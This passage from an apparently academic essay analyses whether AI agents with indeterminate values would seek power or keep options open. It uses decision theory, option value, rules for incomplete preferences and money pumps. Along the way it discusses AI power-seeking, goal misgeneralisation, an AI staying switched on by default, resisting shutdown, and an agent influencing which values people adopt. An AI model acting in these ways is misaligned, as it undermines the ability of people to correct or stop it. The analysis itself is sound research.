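Defenders of the theorems can rely on the external reading. In "Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power", Turner and Tadepalli treat the reward function as a setting that a designer chooses for a training process. A useful process can train agents for many tasks, so changing the setting changes what the trained agent does. They speculate that better algorithms will generally be easier to redirect in this way, and they suggest that different reward settings would give advanced agents different internal goals. If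 they are right, permutations would represent agents that the same process could produce.

Thorstad replies that this conjecture goes well beyond the formal results and covers only agents trained by reinforcement learning. He also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. What is likely to happen depends on the choices designers will actually make, not on choices they could have made without using any judgment. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge part of this. They say their results would not be worrying if the AI's goals matched human interests. For example, people would want a robotic mapmaker to keep itself running. A later section discusses an attempt to count only the goals compatible with an agent's training.

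The defence is therefore strongest for an agent that has ended up with the wrong values. It shows why missing the admissible set could be dangerous, because many of the values just outside it might favour seeking power. But premise 1 and step 4 are about an agent that works from the admissible set itself.

### The case that acceptable values agree

Acceptable versions of human values are a selected group, perhaps selected for agreement on the questions that matter most. The two readings of the will differ over who should get the money, but neither allows the executor to lock the daughters up until she has decided. Thorstad applies similar reasoning to a choice between shutting down and taking enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that the true moral value function would decisively favour shutdown, even though most of its permutations would not. An agent could make the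 right choice even if its training data were far from perfect and its capacity for moral learning were imperfect.

"Instrumental convergence and power-seeking" describes two ways an agent's goals could be bad enough to lead to disaster. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent gives some kinds of human disempowerment much less negative value than it should. In rapid swamping, it values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of success would outweigh the disempowerment of humanity. An agent that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea has imperfect goals but neither fault. A function with either fault would hardly be an acceptable version of human values, so premise 1 appears to exclude both.

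The agreement can also hold when the functions score the disaster very differently. Suppose first that going on in the original fork carries a probability p of a disaster that u1 and u2 both score at −100. Going on is then worth (1 − p) × 1 − 100p on each function, so Stop scores higher on both once p is above about 0.4 per cent. If one function scored the disaster at −50 and the other at −500, Stop would still score higher on both at any risk above 0.8 per cent, because too little is at stake between B and C to justify the risk.

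Thorstad reports a conversation with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, as evidence that AI systems can understand such limits. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed some sensible strategies, but when he asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence that the model could recognise the problem with an aim stated too simply, but one conversation is weak evidence of how an agent would act with real power.

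### The case that they diverge

Acceptable functions may agree about cellars and tumours only because people already have firm judgments about such cases. Those judgments constrain a function in familiar situations but may leave it almost unconstrained elsewhere. "Instrumental convergence and power-seeking" discusses a similar pattern in trained agents, called goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys also came to value the keys. When researchers placed it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

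Thorstad expects systems to make fewer errors of this kind as they become more capable and train in a wider range of environments. That is plausible when there is a right answer to learn, as there was about the chests. But where values are indeterminate, there is no further answer to learn, so more training data can't show which of two acceptable functions is correct. Two functions could agree with every judgment people have ever made and still disagree completely in a new situation, without either being wrong.

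The admissible functions may differ in how they rate disempowerment itself. Thorstad's 2024 paper takes three meanings of the word from the philosopher Adam Bales. People may be dominated, when AI has illegitimate power over them; incapacitated, when they can no longer build flourishing lives; or disenfranchised, when they can no longer influence the key decisions that shape civilisation. These have usually gone together in human history, and the admissible functions would presumably all rate the combination as bad. They might differ on a future in which everybody flourishes but no human decides anything important. Some published views even deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, for example because our successors might be wiser and more numerous. If such views are acceptable, some admissible functions don't rate even the most extreme outcome as bad.

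A simple model shows how the count could again favour going on. Suppose that every admissible function scores the familiar outcome A at 0.9, and that going on allows a choice among unfamiliar outcomes, whose scores vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 across the set. At least one unfamiliar outcome then beats A on 19 per cent of the functions if there are two such outcomes, and on 88 per cent if there are 20. Free variation over many unfamiliar outcomes is enough for this result, and no function has to swap the scores of a flourishing world and a dead one. However, the outcome that beats A may differ from function to function.

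The independence assumption favours this side. Unfamiliar outcomes still have familiar features, such as whether people are alive and whether they consented, and those features would make the functions agree more often. The functions may also all penalise the first step itself, because it bypasses the daughters. If each subtracts 0.05 for this, then with 20 unfamiliar outcomes the share of functions that favour going on falls from 88 to 64 per cent. If each subtracts more than 0.1, the share is zero however many outcomes there are, because no outcome beyond the first step can score above 1 before the deduction.

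Any acceptable function would presumably assign a very large penalty to openly seizing control of a country, even if the long-term results were hard to judge. It might assign none to renting extra storage, or to keeping a copy of the accounts in case somebody needs them later. Many functions could then favour these smaller steps because of outcomes that people have never had to compare.

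## Whether open options are worth anything if the values are never settled

An admissible function may rank a step such as renting storage highly because of what the agent could do afterwards, but that reason depends on what the agent will actually do. If the executor keeps both ways of dividing the estate open and then tosses a coin, the daughters may be no better off than if she had decided at once. Under Premise 5, the agent should act on the rankings that all admissible functions share, and those shared rankings may be different once the calculation includes how the agent will make its later choice.

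### Learning before an irreversible choice

The usual account of why an open option is valuable comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop or preserve wilderness when development is irreversible and nobody yet knows how much good preservation would do. An owner who preserves the land can still develop it after learning that the wilderness has little value, but an owner who develops it can't restore it after learning that it was precious. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which is left out of any calculation that doesn't include the chance to learn. This holds even if the owner doesn't dislike risk. Henry (1974) established the same point in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

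Environmental economists call this extra value option value or quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, discusses how this value relates to the option value that Dixit and Pindyck found in business investment.

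Suppose that an agent will later choose one option x from those still open, and doesn't yet know which function u is correct. If it finds out before it chooses, it gains

E[max u(x)] − max E[u(x)]

where E is the expected value over the possible functions. The first term takes the best option for each function and averages the scores. The second takes the single option with the best average score. In the fork example, suppose there is a sealed letter that is equally likely to name u1 or u2. B and C each have an expected score of 0.5, but an executor who reads the letter in time always gets 1, so she gains 0.5.

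The gain is never negative, because the agent can always choose as it would have done without the information. If the agent will learn nothing before the later choice, the gain is zero, because it will have to choose by the same averages it has now. A hundred open options are then worth no more to it than the best one. Partial evidence gives a partial gain. If a family friend's recollection is right 70 per cent of the time, whichever reading is correct, following it makes going on worth 0.7.

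Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that the value of an open option is distinct from the value of information to the whole decision, though one sets a bound on the other. The letter raises the value of going on by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1, but it improves the executor's overall prospects by only 0.4, because without it she would have stopped and got 0.6. Hanemann adds that some of the results need modifying when the choice is how much to develop, not whether to develop. That matters for an agent that has to decide how many resources to hold.

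Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever the owner did. That assumption holds for the executor if a solicitor is due to deliver the letter next month. But if she can learn only by paying out some of the money and seeing how the daughters react, waiting would teach her nothing.

### Preference for flexibility

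*Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) derives an option value from uncertainty about future preferences rather than about the land, and finds that it can be a powerful motive for conservation. Economists had already studied uncertain preferences in a more general setting. Koopmans raised the subject in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, a 1962 discussion paper published in 1964, and David Kreps gave it a formal theory in 1979.

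Kreps's agent chooses a menu now and one item from it later. Someone who doesn't know whether she will want fish or chicken tomorrow may prefer a menu with both to a menu with either one alone. Kreps assumes that a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one it contains. He also assumes that if adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu brings none either. He proves that an agent who satisfies these conditions values a menu M as if by the formula

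V(M) = Σ max U(x, s)

where the sum runs over the possible future tastes s, and the maximum is over the items x in M. The maximum comes inside the sum because the agent will know her taste when she orders. If she had to order without knowing it, we would add up each item's scores over all the tastes first and then take the best item, and a second dish would add nothing to the better of the two.

*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends this theory. In its model, the agent's choices among menus determine an essentially unique set of possible future tastes, which they do not in Kreps's model. The agent can also prefer commitment. A person on a diet, for example, might want a menu without dessert because she expects to give in to temptation. So even an agent who knows that her later taste will be definite may want fewer options.

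A defender of premise 5 could appeal to Koida (2018), *Indecisiveness, preference for flexibility, and a unique subjective state space*, which gives conditions under which a single set of utility functions explains both an agent's indecision between alternatives and her preferences between menus. She can't decide between two alternatives when the functions rank them differently, and she values a larger menu because any of the functions might describe her later taste. For such an agent, the admissible set is also a list of her possible future tastes. But the conditions describe an agent who already values menus this way. They don't imply that every agent with an admissible set does, or that one of the functions will describe the agent's taste by the time she chooses.

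*Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice* (Kraus and Sagi, 1999) presents a theory of changing tastes that has the same gap. It shows that the set that bounds an agent's potential tastes shrinks "weakly" with time, meaning that it never grows but may stay the same. If the executor's set still contains both u1 and u2 when she divides the estate, the extra time has not made her better able to choose.

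Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017), in *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, give premise 5 more support. They study an agent who follows the rule "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." Under the usual assumptions about choices between menus, even the slightest indecisiveness makes this agent prefer flexibility everywhere, including in choices where she would otherwise have wanted to restrict herself. An AI system built on this rule would therefore preserve its options well beyond the cases that prompted the rule. But the result doesn't give an agent a reason to adopt the rule. It also concerns larger menus and the smaller ones they contain, whereas in the fork, the menu after Go on has B and C but not A, so it doesn't contain the menu after Stop.

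*On the aversion to incomplete preferences* (Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, 2020) considers an agent who doesn't expect to be able to compare her options even when she has to choose. The paper relates its model to Amartya Sen's distinction between tentative incompleteness, which further thought or information might remove, and assertive incompleteness, which is final. Delay can be useful if the incompleteness is tentative, but the paper argues that a clear-headed agent won't expect it to help if the incompleteness is assertive. She may even want a smaller menu. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a prisoner in Auschwitz has to choose which of her two children will die, and she would very likely have preferred not to have the choice.

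In one model, adding an option that the agent can't compare with her best ones makes a menu worse. If she can't compare B and C, she prefers a menu with only one of them to a menu with both. This preference is based on a psychological burden, which an artificial agent may not have. Without that burden, the second option would add no value to the menu instead of reducing it. In both cases, an agent with unresolved preferences doesn't necessarily prefer larger menus.

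### The fork with and without resolution

The value of going on in the fork depends on how the agent will choose between B and C:

| Later choice | Go on, scored by u1 | Go on, scored by u2 |
|---|---|---|
| u1 guides it, so the agent chooses B | 1 | 0 |
| u2 guides it, so the agent chooses C | 0 | 1 |
| A coin toss decides | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Stop scores 0.6 under both functions. Go on scores 1 under each function if that function will also guide the later choice. Both functions favoured going on in the previous section because of this assumption. But the agent chooses between B and C only once, so the assumption can't be true for both functions. If the agent will choose by tossing a coin, Go on scores 0.5 under each function, so both favour Stop.

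Now suppose that one function is correct, and that the agent will discover which one in time with probability p. If it doesn't, it will toss a coin. Whichever function is correct, going on is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5p

which is more than 0.6 when p is above 0.2. The agent therefore doesn't need to be confident that it will find the answer. If waiting costs 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.3. It also depends on the compromise. In general, if A scores a, going on is better when p is above 2a − 1. A compromise worth 0.9 raises the threshold to 0.8, while one worth 0.4 makes going on better even with no chance of learning anything.

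An agent may not know whether its values are indeterminate or merely unknown. If the executor thinks there is an even chance that a letter exists, and an even chance of finding it in time if so, then p is 0.25 and she should go on. This supports premise 5, because an agent can rarely be certain that further inquiry will settle nothing. But the reason to wait is that a fact may exist, and this reason gets weaker as she becomes more confident that her mother never chose between the two ideas of fairness.

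Even if its values are never settled, an agent may still have ordinary facts to learn. Suppose the ill daughter may recover before the executor divides the estate. Her needs would then be the same as her sister's, so equal shares would score 1 under both functions. If the chance of recovery is f, and the executor will toss a coin if she doesn't recover, going on is worth 0.5 + 0.5f under both, and the threshold is again 0.2. Arrow and Fisher's reason for waiting applies here even though the values stay unsettled, because a recovery would make u2 rank B highest, as u1 already does.

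Someone who saw only the second choice couldn't tell a coin toss from a change in taste. If half the executors choose B and half choose C, each may have become convinced of one reading, or all may be tossing coins. Ahn and Sarver study choices between menus together with random later choices from those menus. They establish when the tastes that explain the later choices match the ones the agent anticipated in choosing the menu, and when she completely overlooked some of those tastes. An executor who goes on because she expects to become convinced, but then tosses a coin, has valued the option at 1 and gets an expected score of 0.5.

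### Keeping the compromise available

As the previous section explained, every admissible function favours going on, or is at least neutral, if going on costs nothing and leaves A available, provided that the same function guides both choices. Suppose instead that the agent keeps A, B and C open but still has no resolution when it must choose. Each of the three is unbeaten, in the sense that no other outcome scores higher under both functions. If the agent picks among the unbeaten outcomes at random, its expected score under either function is

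(0.6 + 1 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.533

which is less than the 0.6 it would have got by stopping. So an unsettled agent can lose by gaining options even when it gives nothing up to get them. It would do better to pick A more often, but any chance of tossing a coin between B and C instead keeps the average below 0.6.

An agent that plans on A and keeps to the plan does exactly as well by stopping as by going on, because it will never use B or C. It therefore has no reason to preserve those options unless it might learn something that would change the plan.

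A similar problem affects resources. In the earlier example, a good lawyer raised the executor's chance of getting the outcome she aimed for from 60 to 80 per cent, which helped under either function as long as that function chose the aim. Suppose instead that she tosses a coin to decide whether to aim for B or C:

| Aim | Expected score without the lawyer | Expected score with the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
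| B, scored by u1 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| C, scored by u1 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Coin toss between the two | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The scores under u2 are the same with B and C swapped. The lawyer makes things slightly worse, because the executor now ends up with A by accident only 10 per cent of the time instead of 20, and A is better than an even chance of B or C. If she always aims for A, the lawyer raises her score from 0.56 to 0.58. A resource that makes an agent more effective helps only if the agent has settled what to use it for. Money that improves every outcome for both daughters keeps its value however she chooses, so unsettled values remove only part of the reason to gather resources.

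### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Suppose each daughter favours a different reading of the will, and each thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the executor will eventually adopt hers. Both would prefer the executor to go on, because each expects a score of 0.8 if she does and only 0.6 from the compromise. But their forecasts can't both be right, because the two chances add up to 160 per cent.

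In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for this kind of agreement, in which people agree on what to do but for conflicting reasons. Under the Pareto principle, a social observer, such as a policymaker, should adopt any preference that everyone shares. Mongin thinks the principle is too broad, because a shared preference has no force unless there are reasons for it that the observer could adopt.

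Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor country and a richer, fast-modernising neighbour. Some people in the poor country want their traditional way of life to disappear, and they expect the bridge to bring in enough goods and technology to end it. The rest want to keep their way of life, and they expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin says an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a case for paying for it, or their conflict as a case against it. The organisation can't reach a decision from such reasons alone.

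In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give the example of a duel between two gentlemen, who each value winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six, so both can want the duel only if their beliefs about who will win contradict each other. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't justify the duel by pointing to the gentlemen's agreement, not that the duel must be wrong.

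They therefore restrict the Pareto principle to alternatives for which everyone agrees on the probabilities of outcomes. If everyone is indifferent between two such alternatives, society must be indifferent too. Given standard assumptions about how the individuals and society choose, they prove that this condition holds exactly when society's probabilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities and its utilities are a weighted sum of theirs. Earlier theorems, which also applied the Pareto principle to spurious agreement, had suggested that nobody could combine beliefs and tastes consistently in this way without some form of dictatorship.

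We can apply this to the fork by treating the calculations under u1 and u2 as two individuals. The u1 calculation puts the probability of B at 1, and the u2 calculation puts it at 0. With equal weights, the combined probability of B is 0.5, and the combined utilities are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for each of B and C. Stop is then better by 0.6 to 0.5, although both calculations favoured Go on. The theorem doesn't require equal weights. If u1 had a weight of 0.9 for both probabilities and utilities, going on would be worth 0.82, but an agent that relies so heavily on u1 has nearly settled its values.

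Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that doesn't need weights. It requires that everyone share a preference and that some single belief, if they all held it, could justify that preference for each of them. They treat beliefs differently from tastes because beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong, and contradictory beliefs can't all be right. In the fork, a shared belief that the agent will choose B with probability q makes going on worth q under u1 and 1 − q under u2. Both values would have to exceed A's 0.6, which is impossible because they sum to 1. If A scored only 0.4 under both functions, a shared belief in even odds would justify going on under each, and the agreement would pass the test.

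The original fork therefore fails because of its numbers, not because agreement about open options is always spurious. The fork also doesn't directly refute premise 5. If the agent knows that it will toss a coin, its admissible functions do agree on Stop, and premise 5 implies that it should stop.

### From groups to a single agent

This work is about societies, whereas the argument about open values concerns one agent with several functions. The closest case in it comes from Howard Raiffa, whom Gilboa and colleagues discuss. A decision-maker asks several experts how good each outcome would be and how likely it is. All the experts may prefer one option even though the averages of their utilities and probabilities favour another. Raiffa thought the decision-maker should go by the averages.

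The comparison is imperfect because admissible functions, unlike experts, have no beliefs. The agent has one set of beliefs, which should include a forecast of its own later choice. The forecasts contradict each other only because each calculation assumes the agent will later act on the function used in that calculation. Experts in a group may sincerely disagree in their forecasts, and someone then has to judge between them. The objection is stronger against a single agent because it can avoid the contradiction by using the same forecast in every calculation.

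Some objections to restricting the Pareto principle don't carry over to the agent. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains mostly black balls, then put it back. Each sees only their own ball. Anyone who draws a white ball will think it unlikely that the total number of white balls drawn is even, since the other person probably drew black. If both say so, an observer can work out that both drew white and the number is even, so the observer should reject the belief they share. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a related objection to the condition proposed by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, which can force society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would give up if they pooled their private information. But no information is private to any one admissible function, and the agent can use everything it knows under all of them.

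Mongin also finds spurious unanimity where nobody is uncertain about anything. In a second version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but each thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it doesn't. Mongin thinks the observer still has no reason to endorse their shared preference, because the observer would have to decide which effects are good.

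Applying this verdict to admissible functions would undermine much agreement that seems sound. For example, a fair settlement is better than letting a lawsuit consume the estate on both readings of the will, though one reading is based on equality and the other on provision for need. On the supervaluationist view described earlier, it is true that the settlement is better because it is better on every acceptable way of making "fairly" precise. The difference in reasons does no harm here, since both calculations describe the same events. The agreement on going on in the fork has a narrower fault, because it depends on two different accounts of what the agent will do.

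### Discovering a value and stipulating one

A court could settle the meaning of "fairly" by finding the mother's letter and learning what she meant. Or it might conclude that she never decided, and choose a meaning because the executor has to divide the money. The executor follows the ruling in either case, but only learning what she meant clearly improves the outcome.

If the court discovers that equality was correct, B really does have the full score of 1, since u1 was the right standard from the beginning. If the court stipulates equality, the score depends on which standard we use:

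| Standard | Stop | Go on, then B after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| u1, the function the court adopted | 0.6 | 1 |
| u2, the function it didn't adopt | 0.6 | 0 |
| An equal mixture of the two | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Going on brings a gain only by the adopted standard.

There is a good case for judging the options by the values the agent comes to have. Nobody would tell someone who became a musician, and now cares deeply about music, to judge her life by the values of the lawyer she might have been. Chang's view of commitment supports this, because she holds that committing to one of two options on a par can create a new reason. In Kreps's theory, too, the value of each item depends on the agent's taste when she chooses it, whether or not that taste is correct. And once a court with the authority to interpret the will has chosen one reading, an executor who followed the other would be acting wrongly,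 even if both were acceptable before.

One objection to the adopted standard is that it makes gains very easy to get. An executor could toss a coin between B and C, carry out the result, and then adopt whichever reading makes that division fair. She would always score 1, yet the daughters would receive the same sums with the same probabilities as under the plain coin toss, which scored 0.5. The musician's case is different because coming to love music changes what her life is like, whereas nothing changes for the daughters when the executor relabels a division of money as fair.

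Sometimes the way people settle a question does change the outcome. If the daughters reach an agreement themselves, they may stay on good terms, and both functions may add value for that. Suppose they are equally likely to agree on B or on C, and the agreement adds 0.2 to either. Going on is then worth 0.7 under both functions. That is more than 0.6, so the case for going on doesn't depend on an adopted standard. Any bonus above 0.1 is enough.

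An agent that may settle its values itself also has little reason to keep several options open. If the executor may adopt either reading, she can adopt equality today, aim for B and let C lapse. She needs to keep both available only if she expects to have a better basis for the decision later, or if the decision belongs to someone else. In premise 1 the values are human values, so the right to settle them presumably belongs to people. An agent that waits for people to decide has reason to keep options open, and a later section discusses agents designed to do this. But if we score the agent by whatever values people eventually adopt, it may also gain by influencing their choice. An executor who has already prepared for equal shares would score best by persuading the daughters that they wanted equal shares.

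## How an agent could choose when its admissible functions disagree

An agent that waits for people to settle their values may have to act before they do. It ranks one option above another only when every function in its admissible set does, so in other cases it needs a further rule to choose. Bales and colleagues point out that orthodox decision theory treats agents with incomplete preferences as irrational and gives them no advice. Premise 5 would supply a rule by basing the choice on whatever the functions agree on. There are several rival rules, and in the fork example they differ even on whether the agent should stop.

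### Six decision rules

Researchers developed most of the rules below for agents whose beliefs are a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The rules also apply to an admissible set of functions if we replace an option's expected utility under each distribution with its score under each function.

- Maximality: an option is permissible unless another option scores higher under every function.
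- E-admissibility: an option is permissible only if no other option scores higher than it under some one function in the set.
- Weighted averaging: give each function a weight and choose the option with the highest average score.
- Maximin: choose the option whose lowest score is highest.
- Bewley's rule: keep to the status quo unless some alternative scores higher under every function.
- Majority vote: choose the option that more of the functions favour.

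*What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* traces maximality to Amartya Sen in 1970. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, credits the name to the statistician Peter Walley. The philosopher Isaac Levi, a co-author of that paper, formulated E-admissibility, in which the E stands for expectation. The economist Truman Bewley proposed the status-quo rule. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists him among those who deny that rationality requires complete preferences.

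Maximality compares options two at a time, whereas an E-admissible option must match or beat all its rivals under a single admissible function. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example in which an agent must choose one of six gambles on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28 and 70 per cent. One gamble pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. For every chance of heads in that range, some other gamble has a higher expected payoff, so the safe gamble isn't E-admissible. Maximality still permits it because no single rival is better over the whole range, and maximin selects it.

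### The fork under each rule

In the fork example, the agent can stop, go on to B or go on to C. It can also go on and toss a fair coin to choose between B and C, which scores 0.5 under both functions. The table shows what each rule allows, first with the original compromise and then with a worse one that scores 0.4 under both functions.

| Rule | A scores 0.6 | A scores 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Stop, B or C | Go on: B, C or the toss |
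| E-admissibility with u1 and u2 only | Go on: B or C | Go on: B or C |
| E-admissibility with all their weighted mixtures | Stop, B or C | Go on: B, C or the toss |
| Averaging with equal weights | Stop | Go on: B, C or the toss |
| Maximin | Stop | Go on: the toss |
| Bewley's rule, starting from Stop | Stop | Go on: the toss |
| Vote on the first act | Go on, 2 to 0 | Go on, 2 to 0 |
| Votes between whole plans | Stop, B and C all tie | Go on: the toss beats Stop, 2 to 0 |

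With the original compromise, an agent following the cautious rules stops, because going on to B or C could score 0 and the toss scores less than stopping under both functions. Whether E-admissibility permits stopping depends on which functions are in the set. If the set contains only u1 and u2, A ranks highest under neither, so the agent has to go on. If mixtures of the two are also admissible, A ranks highest whenever the weight on u1 is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the agent may stop.

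The vote on the first act goes the other way because it relies on the incompatible forecasts described in the previous section. When the functions vote on whole plans, which include what the agent will do at the junction, Stop ties one to one with B and with C.

When A scores only 0.4, the agent goes on under every rule, but under several of them it does so only because it can toss a coin. Schervish and colleagues give almost the same case without the coin. One option is worth 1 in the first of two states and 0 in the second, another is worth 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and a third is worth 0.4 in both. The probability of the first state is between 25 and 75 per cent. Maximin chooses the sure 0.4, because each of the other options could have an expected value as low as 0.25. E-admissibility rules out only the sure 0.4, and maximality permits all three options. If the agent can also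 toss a fair coin to choose between the first two options, the toss has an expected value of 0.5 whatever the probability of the first state, and all three rules reject the sure 0.4.

This fits a theorem of Walley's that Schervish and colleagues extend. If an agent can randomise freely among its options, and its set of probabilities contains all its weighted mixtures and its boundary, then maximality and E-admissibility permit the same choices. In the fork, the choice between Stop and Go on then depends on whether A scores more than a fair toss. No rule in the table allows stopping if A scores below 0.5, but most at least permit it if A scores between 0.5 and 1.

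The result for the poorer compromise also assumes that an agent should judge a coin toss by its expected score under each function. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, gives a reason to doubt this assumption. By that standard the agent prefers the toss to A without preferring either B or C to A, which violates negative dominance, the principle described earlier. Lederman proves that for agents with incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of outcomes, negative dominance conflicts with the independence axiom. Under that axiom, if X is better than Y, then a gamble between X and some third thing Z is better than the same gamble with Y in place of X. He suggests exploring theories that keep negative dominance and give up independence. An executor who followed such a theory might be free to sign even the poorer compromise.

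### What the rules agree on and what they assume

Schervish and colleagues chose their three rules partly because all of them reject an option when another scores higher under every distribution. Averaging with positive weights, Bewley's rule and a vote between two plans also reject such an option. So all these rules satisfy the modest version of premise 5, on which an agent should follow a ranking that all its functions share, provided that the ranking is of whole plans.

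In the stronger version, a small gain in resources decides the choice when the functions disagree about everything else. Suppose again that B comes with money worth 0.05, so that B scores (1.05, 0.05) and C scores (0, 1). Maximality and E-admissibility permit either option, the vote ties, and an agent that follows Bewley's rule keeps whichever it already has. But an agent that uses maximin chooses B, because B's worst score is 0.05 and C's is 0. An agent that averages the functions also chooses B if it gives u1 a weight above 0.475. Resources do act as a tie-breaker under these two rules, although both rules also select Stop in the original fork.

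Averaging and maximin need a common scale for the functions, which indeterminate values may not provide. Multiplying every score in u2 by ten, or subtracting 1 from every score, doesn't change the preferences u2 represents. Yet after the multiplication, the equal-weight average is 3.3 for Stop and 5 for C, so averaging then favours going on. After the subtraction, the worst score is −0.4 for Stop and 0 for C, so maximin then favours going on too. The fork example avoids the problem by scoring each function's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. This convention treats the two readings of "fairly" as equally important, but nothing in the mother's values implies that they are.

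Bewley's rule needs no common scale, but someone has to specify the status quo. In the table, the status quo was that the executor signs the compromise. If her existing plan is instead to carry on and divide the estate equally, Stop is better under u2 but worse under u1, so she carries on. If her plan is to carry on and toss a coin, Stop scores higher under both functions, and the rule requires her to stop. For an AI system that is already running, continuing to run is a natural default, and the rule would then keep it running unless stopping scored higher under every admissible function.

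Maximality and E-admissibility often permit several options and give no way to choose among them. Suppose the set includes all the mixtures of u1 and u2. In the original fork, an agent that picks at random among the three permissible plans goes on two times in three, because two of the plans begin that way. If it first picks at random between stopping and going on, it goes on half the time. The values are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from how the agent randomizes. Levi's own theory adds further tests, such as the security of each option. If security means an option's worst score, the agent would stop.

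A majority of the admissible functions matters only if the agent decides by voting. Suppose we add v1 from an earlier section, which scores A at 1, B at 0.8 and C at 0.2, to the original u1 and u2. The vote on the first act is now 2 to 1 for going on. But maximality permits stopping, and averaging with equal weights favors it, because A averages 0.73, B 0.6 and C 0.4. An agent using maximin or Bewley's rule also stops. So "most or all" in step 4 must mean "all" unless the agent decides by voting.

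Voting also has the well-known fault that it can make the agent's preferences circular, like those of Omohundro's traveller, even when no single function's are. Suppose three functions rank the outcomes A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A.

### Money pumps

The rules so far deal with one choice at a time. A money pump is a series of trades that an agent is willing to make at each step, but that leaves it with something worse by its own standards than what it started with. An agent that decides by majority vote among the three functions above would pay a small fee to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and another to swap C for B. It would then have B again, but less money.

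An agent that trades whenever maximality permits can also end up worse off, though less obviously. Suppose the executor has a draft settlement for equal shares with the extra money, which scores (1.05, 0.05). A lawyer offers to replace it with division by need, which scores (0, 1). Neither ranks above the other, so she may accept. He then offers equal shares without the money, which scores (1, 0), and she may accept for the same reason. The two trades leave her 0.05 worse off under both functions, and this can happen even if she knew about both offers from the beginning. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley credits a money pump of this form to Ruth Chang and notes that Gustafsson later discussed it.

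Her preferences permit these trades but don't require them, whereas the agent that votes favours each swap it pays for. Bewley's rule would prevent both trades, because neither is an improvement under both functions. But the rule can also make her miss a gain. If she starts with plain equal shares and could swap them for division by need, and then swap that for equal shares with the money, under the rule she refuses the first trade. She ends up with (1, 0) when she could have had (1.05, 0.05).

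Maximin has its own trouble with choices made over time, and Troffaes notes that the statistician Teddy Seidenfeld has argued against it for this kind of problem. Suppose the executor can either stop with the poorer compromise, worth 0.4, or toss a coin once to choose between B and C. After the toss, she can still abandon the result for a fallback worth 0.3 under both functions. She plans to toss the coin and accept the result, because that plan scores 0.5 under both functions. But whether the coin picks B or C, the worst score of that result is 0, so under maximin she takes the fallback. She ends up with 0.3, when she could have had 0.4 by stopping. If she foresees this, she stops at the start and gets 0.4, which is still less than the 0.5 her original plan offered.

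Many writers on AI safety have used these pumps to argue that a sufficiently advanced system will maximise the expected value of a single utility function. As Thornley describes the argument, any system that doesn't do this risks pursuing strategies that are worse in some respect it cares about and better in none, and an advanced system would avoid such strategies. These writers often add that an expected utility maximiser would probably seek power and resist attempts to switch it off.

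### Completing preferences by commitment

John Wentworth and David Lorell think incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent that has them can do better by committing to more complete ones. They treat the agent as a committee whose members each represent one function and can veto any trade that lowers its score. The committee therefore follows Bewley's rule and misses some gains, but its members can do better by making a deal before the offers arrive.

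Suppose the executor will face one of two equally likely situations. In one, she has B without the bonus and may swap it for C. In the other, she has C and may swap it for B with the bonus.

| Policy | First situation | Second situation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each function vetoes any swap that lowers its score | Keeps B | Keeps C | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Neither function uses its veto | Gets C | Gets B with bonus | (0.525, 0.525) |

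The deal removes u1's veto in the first situation and u2's in the second. Measured by either function, the agent loses in one situation but gains more in the other. The deal leaves the chance of C at a half and only adds the bonus to B. This is Hare's sweetened gamble again, except that the agent now has to commit in advance to get it.

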